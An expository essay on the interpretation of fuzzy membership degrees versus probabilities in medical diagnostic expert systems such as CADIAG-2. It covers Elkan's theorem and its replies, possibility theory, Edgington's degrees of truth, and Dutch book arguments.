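If a diagnostic program treated a degree of membership as a probability, nobody could ever check the number. Booker and colleagues describe a probability as a bet that is settled once the outcome is visible. When two clinicians bet on whether a patient has a clot, an ultrasound scan will usually show who won. No outcome could settle a bet on whether 2.8 cm is severe, so no record of past cases could show that 0.6 was a better number than 0.4.

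### Similarity to a clear case

The ramp can also be read as measuring how close a calf comes to being a clear example of severe swelling, which involves no uncertainty. The smallest clearly severe difference is 4 cm, and the ramp is 3 cm long. The patient's difference is 1.2 cm short of 4 cm, so the degree is 1 − 1.2 ÷ 3 = 0.6. Ruspini (1991), in *On The Semantics Of Fuzzy Logic*, built a formal account of fuzzy logic on this kind of similarity, measured between possible states of the world. Beliakov (1996), in *Fuzzy sets and membership functions based on probabilities*, defines the degree by a distance to a boundary when fuzziness comes from classification, and treats differences of opinion between people as a separate source of fuzziness.

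Phelps (1984), in *Fuzzy Sets, Probability & the Nature of Uncertainty*, applies the distinction to diagnostic programs. Some uncertainty is about how often things happen, and some is about how alike two things are. Counting couches, for example, would not settle whether a psychiatrist's couch is more like a chair or a bed. Phelps also imagines two consultants who predict how long their patients have left to live. If neither is ever exactly right, the share of correct predictions is zero for both, so we have to compare how close their predictions came to decide whom to trust. Statisticians have a standard measure for this, average error, but it is a distance and not a probability.

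Phelps thinks consultants probably work by similarity too, matching an incomplete set of symptoms to the typical picture of a disease instead of calculating frequencies. This seems plausible for many diagnoses. It doesn't follow that they should work this way, since a patient can closely resemble the typical picture of a very rare disease and still be unlikely to have it.

The weak point of the similarity reading is the choice of scale. If a clearly severe case started at 5 cm, the same calf would have a degree of 0.45. It is also not obvious that similarity should fall in a straight line. A survey's estimate of the share of votes can be wrong, but it is less clear what would make a degree of similarity wrong. On this reading, the invented ward's average of 0.33 would be the typical closeness to a clear case, not a probability.

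### Possibility

In 1978 Zadeh applied membership functions to cases where the word is known but the measurement is not. Suppose a colleague reports "severe swelling" over the phone and nobody has measured the calf. The degree of membership for each difference in calf circumference is then its possibility, or how compatible that difference is with the colleague's report. A difference of 2 cm has a possibility of 0.33, 3 cm has 0.67, and 4 cm or more has 1.

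The possibility of one value or another is the larger of their separate possibilities, so the possibility that the difference is 2 or 3 cm is 0.67. Adding them would give 1, which would make "2 or 3 cm" as compatible with the word as 4 cm is. Probabilities do add, so in the invented ward the probability of 2 or 3 cm given the word was 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70.

The maximum rule makes sense if we think of possibility as the ease with which something fits, because a range of measurements fits the word as well as its best-fitting member does. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the rule also follows from the random-set picture if the sets are nested, meaning that of any two, one contains the other. In clinic A, where the sets are nested, half the clinicians would use "moderate" for 2 cm, 3 cm or both, and the maximum rule gives the same 0.5. In clinic B, where the sets are not nested, all of them would,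 so the rule gives the wrong answer. Cutoffs of the form "at least so many centimetres" always produce nested sets.

Each statement also has a certainty, which is 1 minus the possibility of its opposite. The possibility that the calf difference reported by phone is more than 3 cm is 1, because 4 cm fits the word perfectly. The possibility that it is 3 cm or less is 0.67, so the certainty that it is more than 3 cm is 0.33. With no information at all, "clot" and "no clot" both have a possibility of 1 and a certainty of 0, whereas their probabilities would have to add up to 1.

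Dubois and Prade connect possibility with Bayes' theorem. If we know how common each measurement is, we can combine those frequencies with the membership curve to get a probability distribution, as in the ward. If we know nothing about the frequencies, we have only the curve, which they read as a possibility distribution. They say this reading does not apply to a known measurement. Once we measure a difference of 2.8 cm, that difference has a possibility of 1 and all others have 0, and the patient's 0.6 is what they call a grade of truth.

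Confusing these readings has practical consequences. Girometti, Fabris and colleagues (2014), in *Differentiating Small (≤1 cm) Focal Liver Lesions as Metastases or Cysts*, asked two radiologists how confident they were that each of 50 small spots in the liver was a metastasis. The study treated a confidence of 0.8 as a degree of membership of 0.8 in "positive" and 0.2 in "negative", and placed this within possibility theory. But possibility theory requires at least one of two opposites to have a possibility of 1, so 0.8 and 0.2 cannot be possibilities. Each spot was either a metastasis (30 of them) or a cyst (20), so the radiologists' numbers were degrees of belief about a crisp fact, and calling them memberships added nothing. For the less experienced radiologist, the "fuzzy" count of false positives was 2.4 instead of 1, which is the total confidence in metastasis that this radiologist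 gave to the 20 cysts.

### The two bottles

The best-known argument that membership is not a probability comes from James Bezdek, a computer scientist who worked on fuzzy methods for recognising patterns. The web tutorial *Relationship of fuzzy classifiers to statistical classifiers and neural classifiers* retells it. A traveller dying of thirst in the desert receives two bottles. The first is labelled as having a membership of 0.9 in the class of non-poisonous drinks, and the second as having a probability of 0.9 of being non-poisonous. The traveller should take the first bottle. It contains swamp water, which is unpleasant but nearly harmless, while the second contains poison, as one in ten bottles with that label would. Once the bottles are opened and their contents known, the probability that the second is non-poisonous falls from 0.9 to 0, but the first still has a membership of 0.9.

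Woodall and Davis (1994), in *Comments on "Editorial"*, replied that one can use probability much more like Bezdek uses membership. In the example, the membership label describes a liquid whose nature is settled, while the probability label describes one that nobody has identified. A probabilist could also label the swamp water, for instance with the probability that a person who drinks it will fall ill or the share of people who would call it drinkable. Opening the bottle would not change that number either. Bezdek (1994), in *The thirsty traveler visits Gamont*, answered that he did not have a poor opinion of probability but found membership more useful in some cases.

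The example works only if the 0.9 measures similarity in the right respect. If it meant that nine out of ten chemists had called the liquid non-poisonous, the traveller would need to know why the tenth disagreed. If it measured how closely the liquid's chemical make-up resembled that of pure water, water with a lethal trace of arsenic would score higher than swamp water. The first bottle is the safer choice only if the 0.9 measures how harmless the liquid is, and then it is hard to see why anyone would prefer that number to a statement of how ill the drink would make them.

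Bezdek's example shows that a fully identified case can still have a degree of membership between 0 and 1. The voting reading allows this too, since 60% of clinicians may say "severe" about a calf they have all measured.

### When every clinician agrees that the case is borderline

The readings lead to different results if all the clinicians judge the 2.8 cm difference to be a borderline case of severe swelling.

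| Reading | What the 0.6 is | Is it a probability? | If everyone calls the calf borderline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | Share of clinicians who would say "severe" | Yes, about clinicians | The share could be 0, since nobody has said "severe" |
| Likelihood | How well 2.8 cm accounts for the word, compared with the best-fitting difference | No, but it is proportional to one | The same problem, since it starts from how often people use the word |
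| Random set | Chance that the cutoff is 2.8 cm or less | Yes, about the meaning of the word | Possible only if each clinician is unsure of the cutoff |
| Epistemicism | Degree of belief that the calf passes the one true cutoff | Yes, but nobody can check it | Expected, since nobody can know the cutoff |
| Similarity | Closeness to a clear case | No | Expected, since everyone sees the same partial resemblance |
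| Possibility | How compatible 2.8 cm is with "severe" when nobody has measured | No | Doesn't apply to a calf that someone has measured |

The voting reading has a serious problem. A calf that everyone considers borderline and a calf that everyone considers normal could both get no votes for "severe", though they plainly differ. A defender can insist on yes-or-no answers and count answers instead of people. Girometti and colleagues describe an experiment of this sort, in which the same reader sees the same anonymous report on different occasions and either attaches a label to it or does not. If each clinician says "severe" on 60% of occasions, the degree is 0.6 even though the clinicians agree. But they might all answer "no, not quite" every time, and the degree would be 0 again.

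Some of these differences can be tested. Researchers could show clinicians the same calves and ask both for a yes-or-no answer and for a rating of how well "severe" fits. If everyone said yes at 3.5 cm but rated the fit at only 0.8, the voting and similarity curves would differ, and a program would have to use one or the other. If each person has a stable cutoff, nobody should call a 2.5 cm difference severe and a 3 cm difference not severe on otherwise identical legs. Gaines mentions 1969 work by J. T. Reason suggesting that where people set such thresholds is a personal trait, which would favour stable cutoffs.

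Another test would be to introduce an official definition. If a hospital announced that "severe" means a difference of at least 3 cm, the share of clinicians who call a 2.8 cm difference severe should fall towards 0, and so should the probability that the cutoff lies at or below 2.8 cm. A calf with a 2.8 cm difference would still resemble a clear case as much as before. If ratings of fit also fell, that would be evidence that they don't measure similarity alone.

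This kind of experiment could not distinguish epistemicism from a random cutoff, because people who do not know where a hidden boundary lies would hesitate over the same calves and give the same answers as people whose word has no fixed boundary.

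## Can degrees of belief be combined like degrees of truth?

A diagnostic program has to combine the 0.6 for "severe swelling" with other numbers, whatever the 0.6 means. CADIAG-2 does this by taking minimums and maximums, whether the numbers describe symptoms, rules or diseases. The patient has a fever to degree 0.3 and severe swelling to degree 0.6, so CADIAG-2 uses only those two numbers and gives "fever and severe swelling" the smaller degree, 0.3.

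A rule of this kind is truth-functional, which means that the values of a compound statement's parts alone determine its value. Ordinary two-valued logic is also truth-functional, since anyone who knows whether A is true and whether B is true also knows whether "A and B" is true. In probability theory, however, the probabilities of A and B alone do not generally determine the probability of "A and B".

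### Why probabilities do not combine this way

Suppose the probability that a patient has a clot is 0.5. The probability that the patient has no clot is then also 0.5. "The patient has a clot and has no clot" has a probability of 0, while "the patient has a clot and has a clot" means the same as "the patient has a clot", so its probability is 0.5. In both statements, each part has a probability of 0.5, so no formula that uses only the probabilities of the two parts can be correct for both.

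The separate probabilities do limit the answer. Elkan (1994), in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, gives the bounds:

- The probability of "A and B" is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B).
- It is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1, or 0 if that is negative.

Among the Norwegian patients with suspected thrombosis, 20% had a clot and 26% had one calf more than 3 cm larger than the other. From these two figures alone, the share with both could be anything from 0 to 20%. The actual share was 8.6% (113 of 1,312). Taking the minimum of the two figures would give 20%, and multiplying them, which assumes the two are independent, would give 5.2%.

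Some operations on degrees of belief have simple rules. The probability of "not A" is always 1 − P(A). In possibility theory, the possibility of "A or B" is always the larger of the two possibilities, and the certainty of "A and B" is always the smaller of the two certainties. But no measure of uncertainty about crisp statements can have such rules for "and", "or" and "not" all at once, unless it gives every statement a value of 0 or 1. Didier Dubois, Henri Prade and Philippe Smets make this point in a reply to Elkan and note that the statistician Bruno de Finetti had already seen it in the 1930s.

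In another reply, Christopher deSilva and Yianni Attikiouzel give the example of a plane that has crashed somewhere remote, where nobody knows whether a passenger called John Doe survived. If "John Doe is alive" has a value of 0.5, then so does "John Doe is dead", and by the minimum rule it is half true that he is both. DeSilva and Attikiouzel take this as an argument against fuzzy logic. Dubois, Prade and Smets would answer that being alive is crisp, so the 0.5 is a degree of belief, and the minimum rule was meant only for degrees of truth. But having a thrombosis is crisp too, so by the same reasoning the minimum rule shouldn't be used to combine a doctor's degrees of belief about whether a patient has one.

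### A theorem against fuzzy logic

Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argued that the rules cause trouble even for degrees of truth. The argument first appeared at an AI conference in 1993. A revised version came out in 1994, together with fifteen replies. It makes four assumptions:

- "A and B" has the smaller of the two degrees.
- "A or B" has the larger of the two degrees.
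- "Not A" has 1 minus the degree of A.
- Logically equivalent statements have the same degree.

In classical logic, two statements are equivalent if they are true in exactly the same cases. Here are two equivalent statements about fever and swelling:

- The patient does not have a fever without severe swelling.
- Either the swelling is severe, or the patient has neither a fever nor severe swelling.

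Both statements are ways of writing "if the patient has a fever, the swelling is severe". If "fever" and "severe" are crisp, there are four kinds of patient, and each statement is false only for a patient who has a fever but not severe swelling.

Now take a patient with a temperature of 37.75 °C and a difference between the calves of 2 cm. On the ramps in this example, the degree of fever is 1/4 and the degree of severe swelling is 1/3. The two statements then have different degrees:

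- First statement: 1 − min(1/4, 1 − 1/3) = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.
- Second statement: max(1/3, min(1 − 1/4, 1 − 1/3)) = max(1/3, 2/3) = 0.67.

For the patient with a temperature of 37.8 °C and a difference of 2.8 cm, they have degrees of 0.7 and 0.6.

Elkan's proof starts from the requirement that the two statements always have the same degree. No statements A and B can then have degrees of 1/4 and 1/3, or any other degrees where A's is lower than B's and B's is lower than 0.5. Swapping A and B, or replacing either with its negation, gives seven more versions of the argument. Together, the eight versions rule out every pair except those in which B has either the same degree as A or 1 minus that degree. If "fever" is true to degree 0.3, every other statement must have a degree of 0.3 or 0.7. If any statement is completely true, every other one must be completely true or completely false.

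### What the replies disputed

Most of the replies came from fuzzy logic researchers, and several were angry. They mainly objected to the fourth assumption. Dubois, Prade and Smets wrote that no author on fuzzy sets had ever seriously considered giving the same degree to all classically equivalent statements. Zadeh showed how such statements can have different degrees in fuzzy logic. The second statement about fever and swelling can be expanded into "(no fever or severe swelling) and (severe swelling or no severe swelling)". In classical logic the second bracket is always true, by the law of excluded middle, so it doesn't affect the truth of the whole statement. In fuzzy logic the second bracket has a degree of max(0.6, 0.4) = 0.6 for the 2.8 cm calf, which lowers the degree of the whole statement from 0.7 to 0.6.

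By design, the law of excluded middle does not hold in fuzzy logic. In Dubois, Prade and Smets's example, a man who is 1.75 m tall may be neither completely tall nor completely not tall, so "tall or not tall" has a degree of only 0.5. Enrique Ruspini added that Elkan's long proof was unnecessary. If A has degree t, requiring "A or not A" to be fully true means requiring max(t, 1 − t) = 1, which only the degrees 0 and 1 satisfy. In Ruspini's view, Elkan had shown only that fuzzy logic and classical logic are different systems. Many classical laws do hold in fuzzy logic. For example, "not (A and B)" has the same degree as "not A or not B".

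George Klir and Bo Yuan also claimed that the proof was faulty, because it uses eight equivalences and the theorem mentions only one. Elkan replied that the condition applies to any statements put in place of A and B, including negated ones. That answer seems right. In a reply, Oscar Garcia reached the same result by drawing the possible pairs of degrees as a square. Each equivalence rules out a triangle, and four together rule out everything except the two diagonals.

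The theorem is correct, but it does not show that fuzzy logic is inconsistent. The fourth assumption is somewhat excusable, since Ruspini traces it to Brian Gaines, who had listed it among the axioms of fuzzy logic without specifying which statements count as equivalent. The assumption is harmless if only statements that always have the same degree of truth count as equivalent.

Elkan makes a better argument in his rejoinder. Anyone who rejects the law of excluded middle must also reject many other logical equivalences that don't resemble it, and people who maintain a large set of rules may use one without noticing. Suppose an expert wants separate rules for severe swelling with a fever and severe swelling without one. Together, these conditions seem equivalent to "severe swelling". But for a 2.8 cm difference and a temperature of 38.0 °C, "severe swelling" has a degree of 0.6, while "severe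 swelling with a fever, or severe swelling without one" has a degree of max(min(0.6, 0.5), min(0.6, 0.5)) = 0.5. Splitting the rule changes the result, although the expert only wanted to reorganise it.

A system with degrees between 0 and 1 therefore cannot keep both truth-functionality and all the classical equivalences. Fuzzy logic gives up some of the equivalences, and probability theory gives up truth-functionality. Giving up truth-functionality is much easier to defend for a crisp disease, since "the patient has a clot or has no clot" is certain before anyone does a scan.

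### Evidence that reinforces other evidence

Elkan's other example concerns evidence. In a pile of melons, a watermelon is defined as a melon that is red inside and green outside. For one melon, the evidence that it is red inside has strength 0.5, and the evidence that it is green outside has strength 0.8. The minimum rule gives "watermelon" a strength of 0.5. Elkan objects that the result should be higher because the two pieces of evidence support each other.

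Dubois, Prade and Smets call this a strange requirement, because the probability that two things are both true can't exceed the probability of either. That is correct, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the colour of the outside is also evidence about the inside. Suppose that a fifth of the melons are watermelons, and that the others are neither red inside nor green outside. Suppose also that a glimpse of the inside alone would raise the probability of a watermelon from 0.2 to 0.5, a likelihood ratio of 4, and that a look at the rind alone would raise it to 0.8, a likelihood ratio of 16. If the two observations are conditionally independent, the odds after both are 0.25 × 4 × 16 = 16, or a probability of 94%. The upper bound still holds, because the probability that the melon is red inside has also risen to 94%.

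The 0.5 therefore needed revising once someone had looked at the rind. A truth-functional rule can't make that revision, because the revision depends on how the two findings are related. CADIAG-2 has the same problem with the patient in the example, whose four days in bed did not raise the degree for thrombosis.

Garcia blames the way the example is written, arguing that findings meant to count separately should each have their own rule instead of being joined with "and". In CADIAG-2 this would help only a little, because the strongest rule alone determines the result. Ronald Yager proposes a different operation, a uninorm, which has a neutral value. Two numbers above the neutral value give a result at least as high as the larger one, and two numbers below it give a result no higher than the smaller one. With a neutral value of 0.3, the melon would get at least 0.8.

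A uninorm gives the result Elkan wanted for melons, but it still uses only the two numbers. It would therefore also reinforce "swollen calf" with "swollen leg", which may describe the same swelling.

The computer scientist B. Chandrasekaran ran into this difficulty while building programs for medical diagnosis in the 1980s. His group found that experts combined evidence differently from one problem to the next. A single rule would combine strong and medium evidence in the same way whether it came from two blood tests for liver disease or two for heart disease. The group therefore wrote a separate combination rule for each problem.

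Chandrasekaran also mentions an experiment suggesting that the choice of formula is less important than it might seem. Researchers made MYCIN's certainty factors much coarser, and the program solved its test cases as well as before. Its rules usually supported the right answer so strongly that small differences between the numbers didn't matter. Such differences are more likely to matter in rheumatology, where diagnoses often rest on many weak findings.

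### Do vague words combine truth-functionally?

The failures so far have involved uncertainty about crisp facts, so defenders of fuzzy logic can accept all of them and still hold that truth-functional rules suit vague words. But suppose one calf measures 2.5 cm more around than the other, which makes the degree of "severe swelling" 0.5. Suppose also that "moderate" is the next grade down and that its degree falls as the degree of "severe" rises, so that it is also 0.5 here.

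The calf's swelling is between moderate and severe, so "the swelling is moderate" and "the swelling is severe" are each true to degree 0.5. "The swelling is moderate or severe" seems completely true, but "the swelling is severe or severe" should be only half true, because it repeats a single claim. Since both statements combine 0.5 with 0.5, a truth-functional "or" must give them the same degree, and at least one result will be wrong. The maximum gives 0.5 for both, which seems too low for the first.

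"And" has a similar problem. If one patient has a 2.5 cm difference and another has a 2.8 cm difference, nobody who understands "severe" would at all accept the statement "the first patient's swelling is severe and the second patient's is not", since the second calf is more swollen. The minimum rule still gives the statement a degree of min(0.5, 1 − 0.6) = 0.4.

The philosopher Dorothy Edgington concludes in *Vagueness by Degrees* (1997) that degrees of truth exist but are not truth-functional. On her account, they have the same structure as probabilities, although they do not measure uncertainty:

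- Degree of "A and B" = degree of A × degree of B, supposing that A counts as true.
- Degree of "A or B" = degree of A + degree of B − degree of "A and B".

If we count the 2.5 cm calf as severely swollen, we no longer count it as moderately swollen, so "moderate and severe" has a degree of 0.5 × 0 = 0, and "moderate or severe" has a degree of 0.5 + 0.5 − 0 = 1. Once we count the calf as severely swollen, "severe" has a degree of 1, so "severe and severe" has a degree of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and "severe or severe" has a degree of 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. Both answers are now right. The answer about the two patients is also right, because counting a 2.5 cm difference as severe means counting 2.8 cm as severe too.

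Edgington also objects to the minimum rule when the words describe different properties. A ball that is clearly red and borderline small is a better example of a small red ball than one that is borderline in both respects, but the minimum rule gives "small red ball" the same degree of truth for both.

Defenders of truth-functional degrees can reply that fuzzy logic has more than one "or". *Fuzzy logic and probability* (Hájek, Godo and Esteva, 2013, first published in 1995) uses Łukasiewicz logic, which has two. One takes the larger degree, and the other adds the degrees and stops at 1. Adding correctly gives "moderate or severe" a degree of 1, but it wrongly gives "severe or severe" a degree of 1 too. Each operation is truth-functional, but a program can get both phrases right only if someone chooses the "or" to suit the words, so the choice depends on more than the degrees.

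A more practical reply is to give "moderate or severe" its own membership curve. The program would then look up the degree at 2.5 cm and find 1, without combining anything. A careful designer would do this, and it works well for a measured finding, but less well for pain, where the only inputs are the patient's own ratings of "moderate" and "severe". A defender could also accept that "moderate or severe" is half true of this calf, but few clinicians are likely to agree.

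Edgington's rules require someone to supply a conditional degree for each pair of statements, and this requirement was one of the main complaints about Bayesian programs. Truth-functional rules need no extra numbers, which makes them a reasonable approximation for unrelated findings such as fever and swelling, but not for neighbouring words on one scale. Hájek and colleagues say that degrees of truth allow a truth-functional treatment but don't require one, and they mention a fuzzy logic by Giangiacomo Gerla that is not truth-functional.

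### What the numbers in CADIAG-2 could mean

CADIAG-2 applies its operations to diseases as well as to vague findings. In *Medical fuzzy expert systems and reasoning about beliefs*, Hájek and Harmancová (1994) use the program's rule for ankylosing spondylitis as an example. The rule's two numbers are relative frequencies, which behave like probabilities, but the program uses them as truth values. Hájek and Harmancová ask whether this is justified.

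Suppose that the strengths of the two rules for the patient with the swollen calf come from counting patients. The strength is 0.4 for severe swelling because 40 of 100 patients with it have a clot, and 0.3 for bed rest because 30 of 100 patients who have been in bed have one. If 20 patients are in both groups, anywhere from none to all of those 20 could have a clot. CADIAG-2 gives a patient in both groups 0.4 regardless of how many of the 20 have one.

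Hájek and Harmancová find a similar confusion in PNEUMON-IA, a program for pneumonia. One of its rules has "bacterial disease is possible" among its conditions and concludes that a certain group of bacteria is "quite possible". The program seems to treat these phrases as degrees of truth. But a patient presumably either has a bacterial disease or does not, so "possible" expresses a belief about it. Hájek and Harmancová do not dispute that both programs may work well in practice, since careful tuning and short chains of reasoning can make up for a weak theory.

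Ciabattoni and colleagues later tried to give CADIAG-2 a theory by building three formal versions of the program, each with a different interpretation of the numbers.

In the version based on fuzzy logic, every number is a degree of compatibility, so a result of 0.4 for thrombosis means that the patient's findings fit the suspicion of thrombosis to degree 0.4. This version can draw every conclusion that CADIAG-2 draws, and a few more. Suppose that a finding fully confirms a disease under one rule, and its absence fully confirms the same disease under another. If nobody has checked for the finding, CADIAG-2 concludes nothing. In the fuzzy logic, either the finding or its absence must have a degree of at least 0.5, so the disease does too, while in classical logic the disease would be certain.

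This version gives no reason why a rule should pass on the minimum of its own strength and the degree of the finding. Ciabattoni and colleagues' best argument for the minimum is that it depends only on which number is larger, so the exact values matter less. They doubt anyone can say much more in its favour.

In the version based on probability, the degree of a finding is the probability that the finding is present, and the strength of a rule is the probability of the disease given the finding. CADIAG-2's calculations are inconsistent with this interpretation. Suppose a clinician is 60% sure that the difference between a patient's calves is more than 3 cm. In the Norwegian data, 33% of patients with such a difference had a clot, as did 15% of the others. The probability of a clot is then the weighted average, 0.6 × 0.33 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.26, but CADIAG-2 would give 0.33, the minimum of 0.6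 and 0.33. To reproduce the program's results, Ciabattoni and colleagues had to copy its minimum and maximum rules into their probabilistic version, although probability theory does not support them. This version also covers only rules whose condition is a single finding.

The version based on possibility theory is the only one that separates vagueness from uncertainty. Findings have degrees of truth, a disease is either present or absent, and the program outputs the degree of certainty that it is present. This seems the most natural reading of CADIAG-2, but it leads to a contradiction when a finding points to two diseases that exclude each other. If the finding supports one with strength 0.8 and the other with strength 0.7, it follows that the patient has both with certainty 0.7, although nobody can have both. Probability theory also rules out 0.8 and 0.7, because they add up to more than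 1, but it allows 0.5 and 0.4, which possibility theory does not. This is a serious limitation because doctors often have two competing diagnoses in mind.

Milan Daniel, Petr Hájek and Phuong Nguyen complained in 1997 that a user who sees a number next to a diagnosis may ask, "How should I actually understand this number?" Ciabattoni and colleagues answer that the critics wrongly expected a probability. They say that the program takes in compatibilities and produces compatibilities, which show how strongly the findings hint at a disease. This position is consistent, but it fits poorly with the designers' definition of the strengths as proportions of patients. In practice, the designers estimated most of the strengths from doctors' advice because they had too few patient records to count. A clinician also cannot work out from a compatibility of 0.4 how many patients with that result have a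 clot.

### Contradictions among the rules

Translating CADIAG-2's rules into logic or probability theory also lets a computer search them for contradictions. There are about 20,000 rules, too many for anyone to check by reading. The searches covered the rules that connect a single finding or disease with another, which are all but 81 of the total.

The search based on fuzzy logic found 11 minimal groups of contradictory rules. One group concerns chorea minor, a disorder of jerky, involuntary movements that can follow a streptococcal infection:

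- If the patient has chorea minor, exclude reactive arthritis.
- If the patient does not have reactive arthritis, exclude rheumatic fever.
- If the patient has chorea minor, suspect rheumatic fever with strength 0.99.

Unless another rule confirmed the disease, the exclusion would override the 0.99, and CADIAG-2 would remove rheumatic fever from the list for a patient who clearly has chorea minor, a recognised sign of rheumatic fever. The second rule seems to be the mistaken one.

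The search based on probability theory found many more conflicts, 695 in all, including those from the other search. Ciabattoni and colleagues describe four patterns:

| What the rules imply | Conflicts |
|---|---|
| Everyone with B has C, but a finding makes B more probable than C | 420 |
| B and C exclude each other, but a finding gives them probabilities that add up to more than 1 | 5 |
| Everyone with a finding has B and everyone with B has C, but the finding makes C less than certain | 1 |
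| B and C exclude each other and each always comes with D, but a finding makes D less probable than B and C together | 269 |

These numbers are less alarming than they look, because tiny changes to the rules would remove the conflicts. In the most common pattern, it is enough to replace "everyone with B has C" with "99.9% of people with B have C". The patients with the finding may be so few that they all belong to the exceptional 0.1%, so the three rules no longer contradict one another. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a set of rules is medically right, since the repaired rules would pass while still describing a very unlikely group of patients.

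Neither search covered the 81 rules with compound conditions, which contain the full definitions of the rheumatic diseases. Some of these rules require at least a certain number of findings from a list, and writing out every combination can take up to 30 million alternatives. The probabilistic search isn't feasible for these rules, while the fuzzy search is possible in principle but would need better software.

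### "Probable" as a vague word

Hájek and colleagues used fuzzy logic for probabilities without treating the probability of a statement as its degree of truth. If the probability of a clot is 0.45, "the patient has a clot" is still either true or false. But "a clot is probable" is vague, in the same way as "the temperature is high", and they let it be true to degree 0.45.

The difference matters when statements are joined by "and". For the patient with a probability of 0.45, "a clot is probable, and the absence of a clot is probable" has a degree of min(0.45, 0.55) = 0.45, which is harmless because it only means that the case is undecided. But "it is probable that the patient both has a clot and has no clot" has a degree of 0. A program that treats the two statements as equivalent repeats the mistake in the story of John Doe.

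The logic needs axioms that tie the degrees of these statements to one another. For example, "not A is probable" must have 1 minus the degree of "A is probable". For "or", the axiom uses Łukasiewicz's "if", which has a degree of 1 − *x* + *y* when the condition has degree *x* and the conclusion has a lower degree *y*, and a degree of 1 otherwise:

- "A or B is probable" has the same degree as "if (if A is probable, then A and B is probable), then B is probable".

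This is the ordinary addition rule for probabilities. In the Norwegian figures, a clot (A) has a probability of 0.20, a calf difference of more than 3 cm (B) has 0.26, and both together have 0.09. The inner "if" then has a degree of 1 − 0.20 + 0.09 = 0.89, and the outer one 1 − 0.89 + 0.26 = 0.37. The addition rule also gives 0.20 + 0.26 − 0.09 = 0.37. Hájek and colleagues prove that a set of degrees satisfies all their axioms exactly when the degrees form a probability distribution. Anything that follows from the axioms and some further assumptions therefore holds for every probability distribution that fits those assumptions.

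The "or" axiom includes "A and B is probable" as a separate statement with its own degree of truth. The logic is truth-functional, but it does not determine the probability of a combination from the probabilities of its parts. Someone still has to supply the combined probability or accept a range.

A rule such as "if severe swelling is probable, then a clot is probable" is also weaker in this logic than in CADIAG-2. In Hájek and Harmancová's earlier version, a rule with strength 0.4 guarantees that the probability of a clot is at least the probability of the swelling minus 0.6. If the swelling is certain, the probability of a clot is at least 0.4. If the swelling has a probability of 0.6, the rule guarantees nothing, whereas CADIAG-2 would still give 0.4. Hájek and Harmancová stress that such a rule does not express a conditional probability, which is what a clinician usually wants to know.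 Hájek and colleagues suggest ways to extend the logic to conditional probabilities.

Their logic applies "is probable" only to crisp statements. It can handle "a difference of at least 3 cm is probable", but it can handle "severe swelling is probable" only after someone decides where "severe" begins.

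## Is probability theory sufficient on its own?

Probability theory alone can represent uncertainty about whether "the patient has a clot" is true. In the 1980s, researchers had a heated debate over whether it could also handle "the patient has severe swelling". Designers of diagnostic programs could then choose between several ways to represent uncertainty, including certainty factors and fuzzy logic, and some researchers argued that probability was all they needed.

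### The case for probability alone

Peter Cheeseman argued in *In Defense of Probability* (1985) that the rival methods arose because their inventors mistook probabilities for frequencies, which are often missing or misleading. For example, one success in one trial is a frequency of 100%, but nobody should be certain that the next trial will succeed. Cheeseman read every probability as a degree of belief given particular evidence, so two clinicians with different evidence can rightly give different probabilities.

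MYCIN's designers reported that an expert would accept that three laboratory findings supported streptococcus to degree 0.7, but not that they supported "not streptococcus" to degree 0.3. They concluded that evidence for and evidence against needed separate numbers. Cheeseman replied that they had left out the starting probability. If it was 0.01, the findings raised the probability of streptococcus to 0.7 and lowered the probability of "not streptococcus" from 0.99 to 0.3. The 0.3 is only the remaining doubt, so probability theory resolves the puzzle on its own.

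Critics also objected that a single number cannot show how well someone knows a probability. Cheeseman compared a fair die with a loaded die whose favoured face is unknown. The probability of a six is 1/6 for both, but further throws would probably change it only for the loaded die. A spread around 1/6 can represent this difference. The spread matters when someone could still collect more evidence, but it doesn't change a decision they have to make now. Under Cheeseman's general test, a distinction between kinds of uncertainty is useful only if it changes what someone would do.

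In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician Dennis Lindley (1987) went further and called probability "the only satisfactory description of uncertainty". He challenged supporters of fuzzy logic and other methods to name anything that probability could not do better. Defending the word "only" requires showing that every other way of handling degrees of belief goes wrong, and two well-known arguments try to do this.

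### Odds that guarantee a loss

We can treat a degree of belief as the price at which someone would buy or sell a bet that pays £1 if a statement is true. If a clinician's degree of belief is 0.6 for "clot" and also 0.6 for "no clot", the clinician should be willing to buy both bets for £1.20 in total. Exactly one will pay £1, so the clinician loses 20p whatever the scan shows. If both prices were 30p, someone could buy both bets from the clinician for 60p and collect £1.

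A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The idea goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, prices that violate the axioms of probability always allow such a set of bets. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that prices obeying the axioms never allow one.

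The minimum rule fails this test for beliefs about crisp statements. A clinician who gave "clot" and "no clot" 0.5 each and followed the rule would also give 0.5 to both being true, and so would pay 50p for a £1 bet that can never pay out.

People can refuse to bet, and the philosopher Alan Hájek points out that the same inconsistent prices would also let a lucky clinician collect a guaranteed gain. The argument works better if the loss is treated only as a symptom of inconsistency. The clinician who would pay £1.20 for a certain £1 has valued the same thing in two incompatible ways, which is a fault even if no bookmaker exploits it.

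The argument also assumes that a person will buy and sell a bet at the same price, which is easier to reject. A clinician who knows very little might pay only 10p for a bet on a clot but sell it only at 40p. Lawry (2014) explains in *Probability, Fuzziness and Borderline Cases* that Peter Walley's theory of betting allows this and leads to a lower and an upper probability instead of a single one. This departs from Lindley's position but doesn't help fuzzy logic much, since it concerns ignorance and not vagueness.

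Lindley also used scoring rules, which penalise a stated degree of belief for its distance from the truth. Under one such rule, the penalty is the squared distance from 1 if the statement is true and from 0 if it is false. A clinician who gives "clot" and "no clot" 0.6 each then has a total penalty of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, whichever is true. Giving each 0.5 would have led to a lower total, 0.50, in either case.

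### Cox's theorem

The physicist Richard Cox published an argument without bets in 1946. Cheeseman summarises its conditions roughly as follows:

- A real number can represent how plausible a statement is.
- The two ends of the scale agree with ordinary logic.
- Evidence that makes a statement slightly more plausible makes its negation slightly less plausible.
- The order of the calculation makes no difference.
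- The calculation uses all the available evidence where possible.
- Equivalent problems have the same plausibility.

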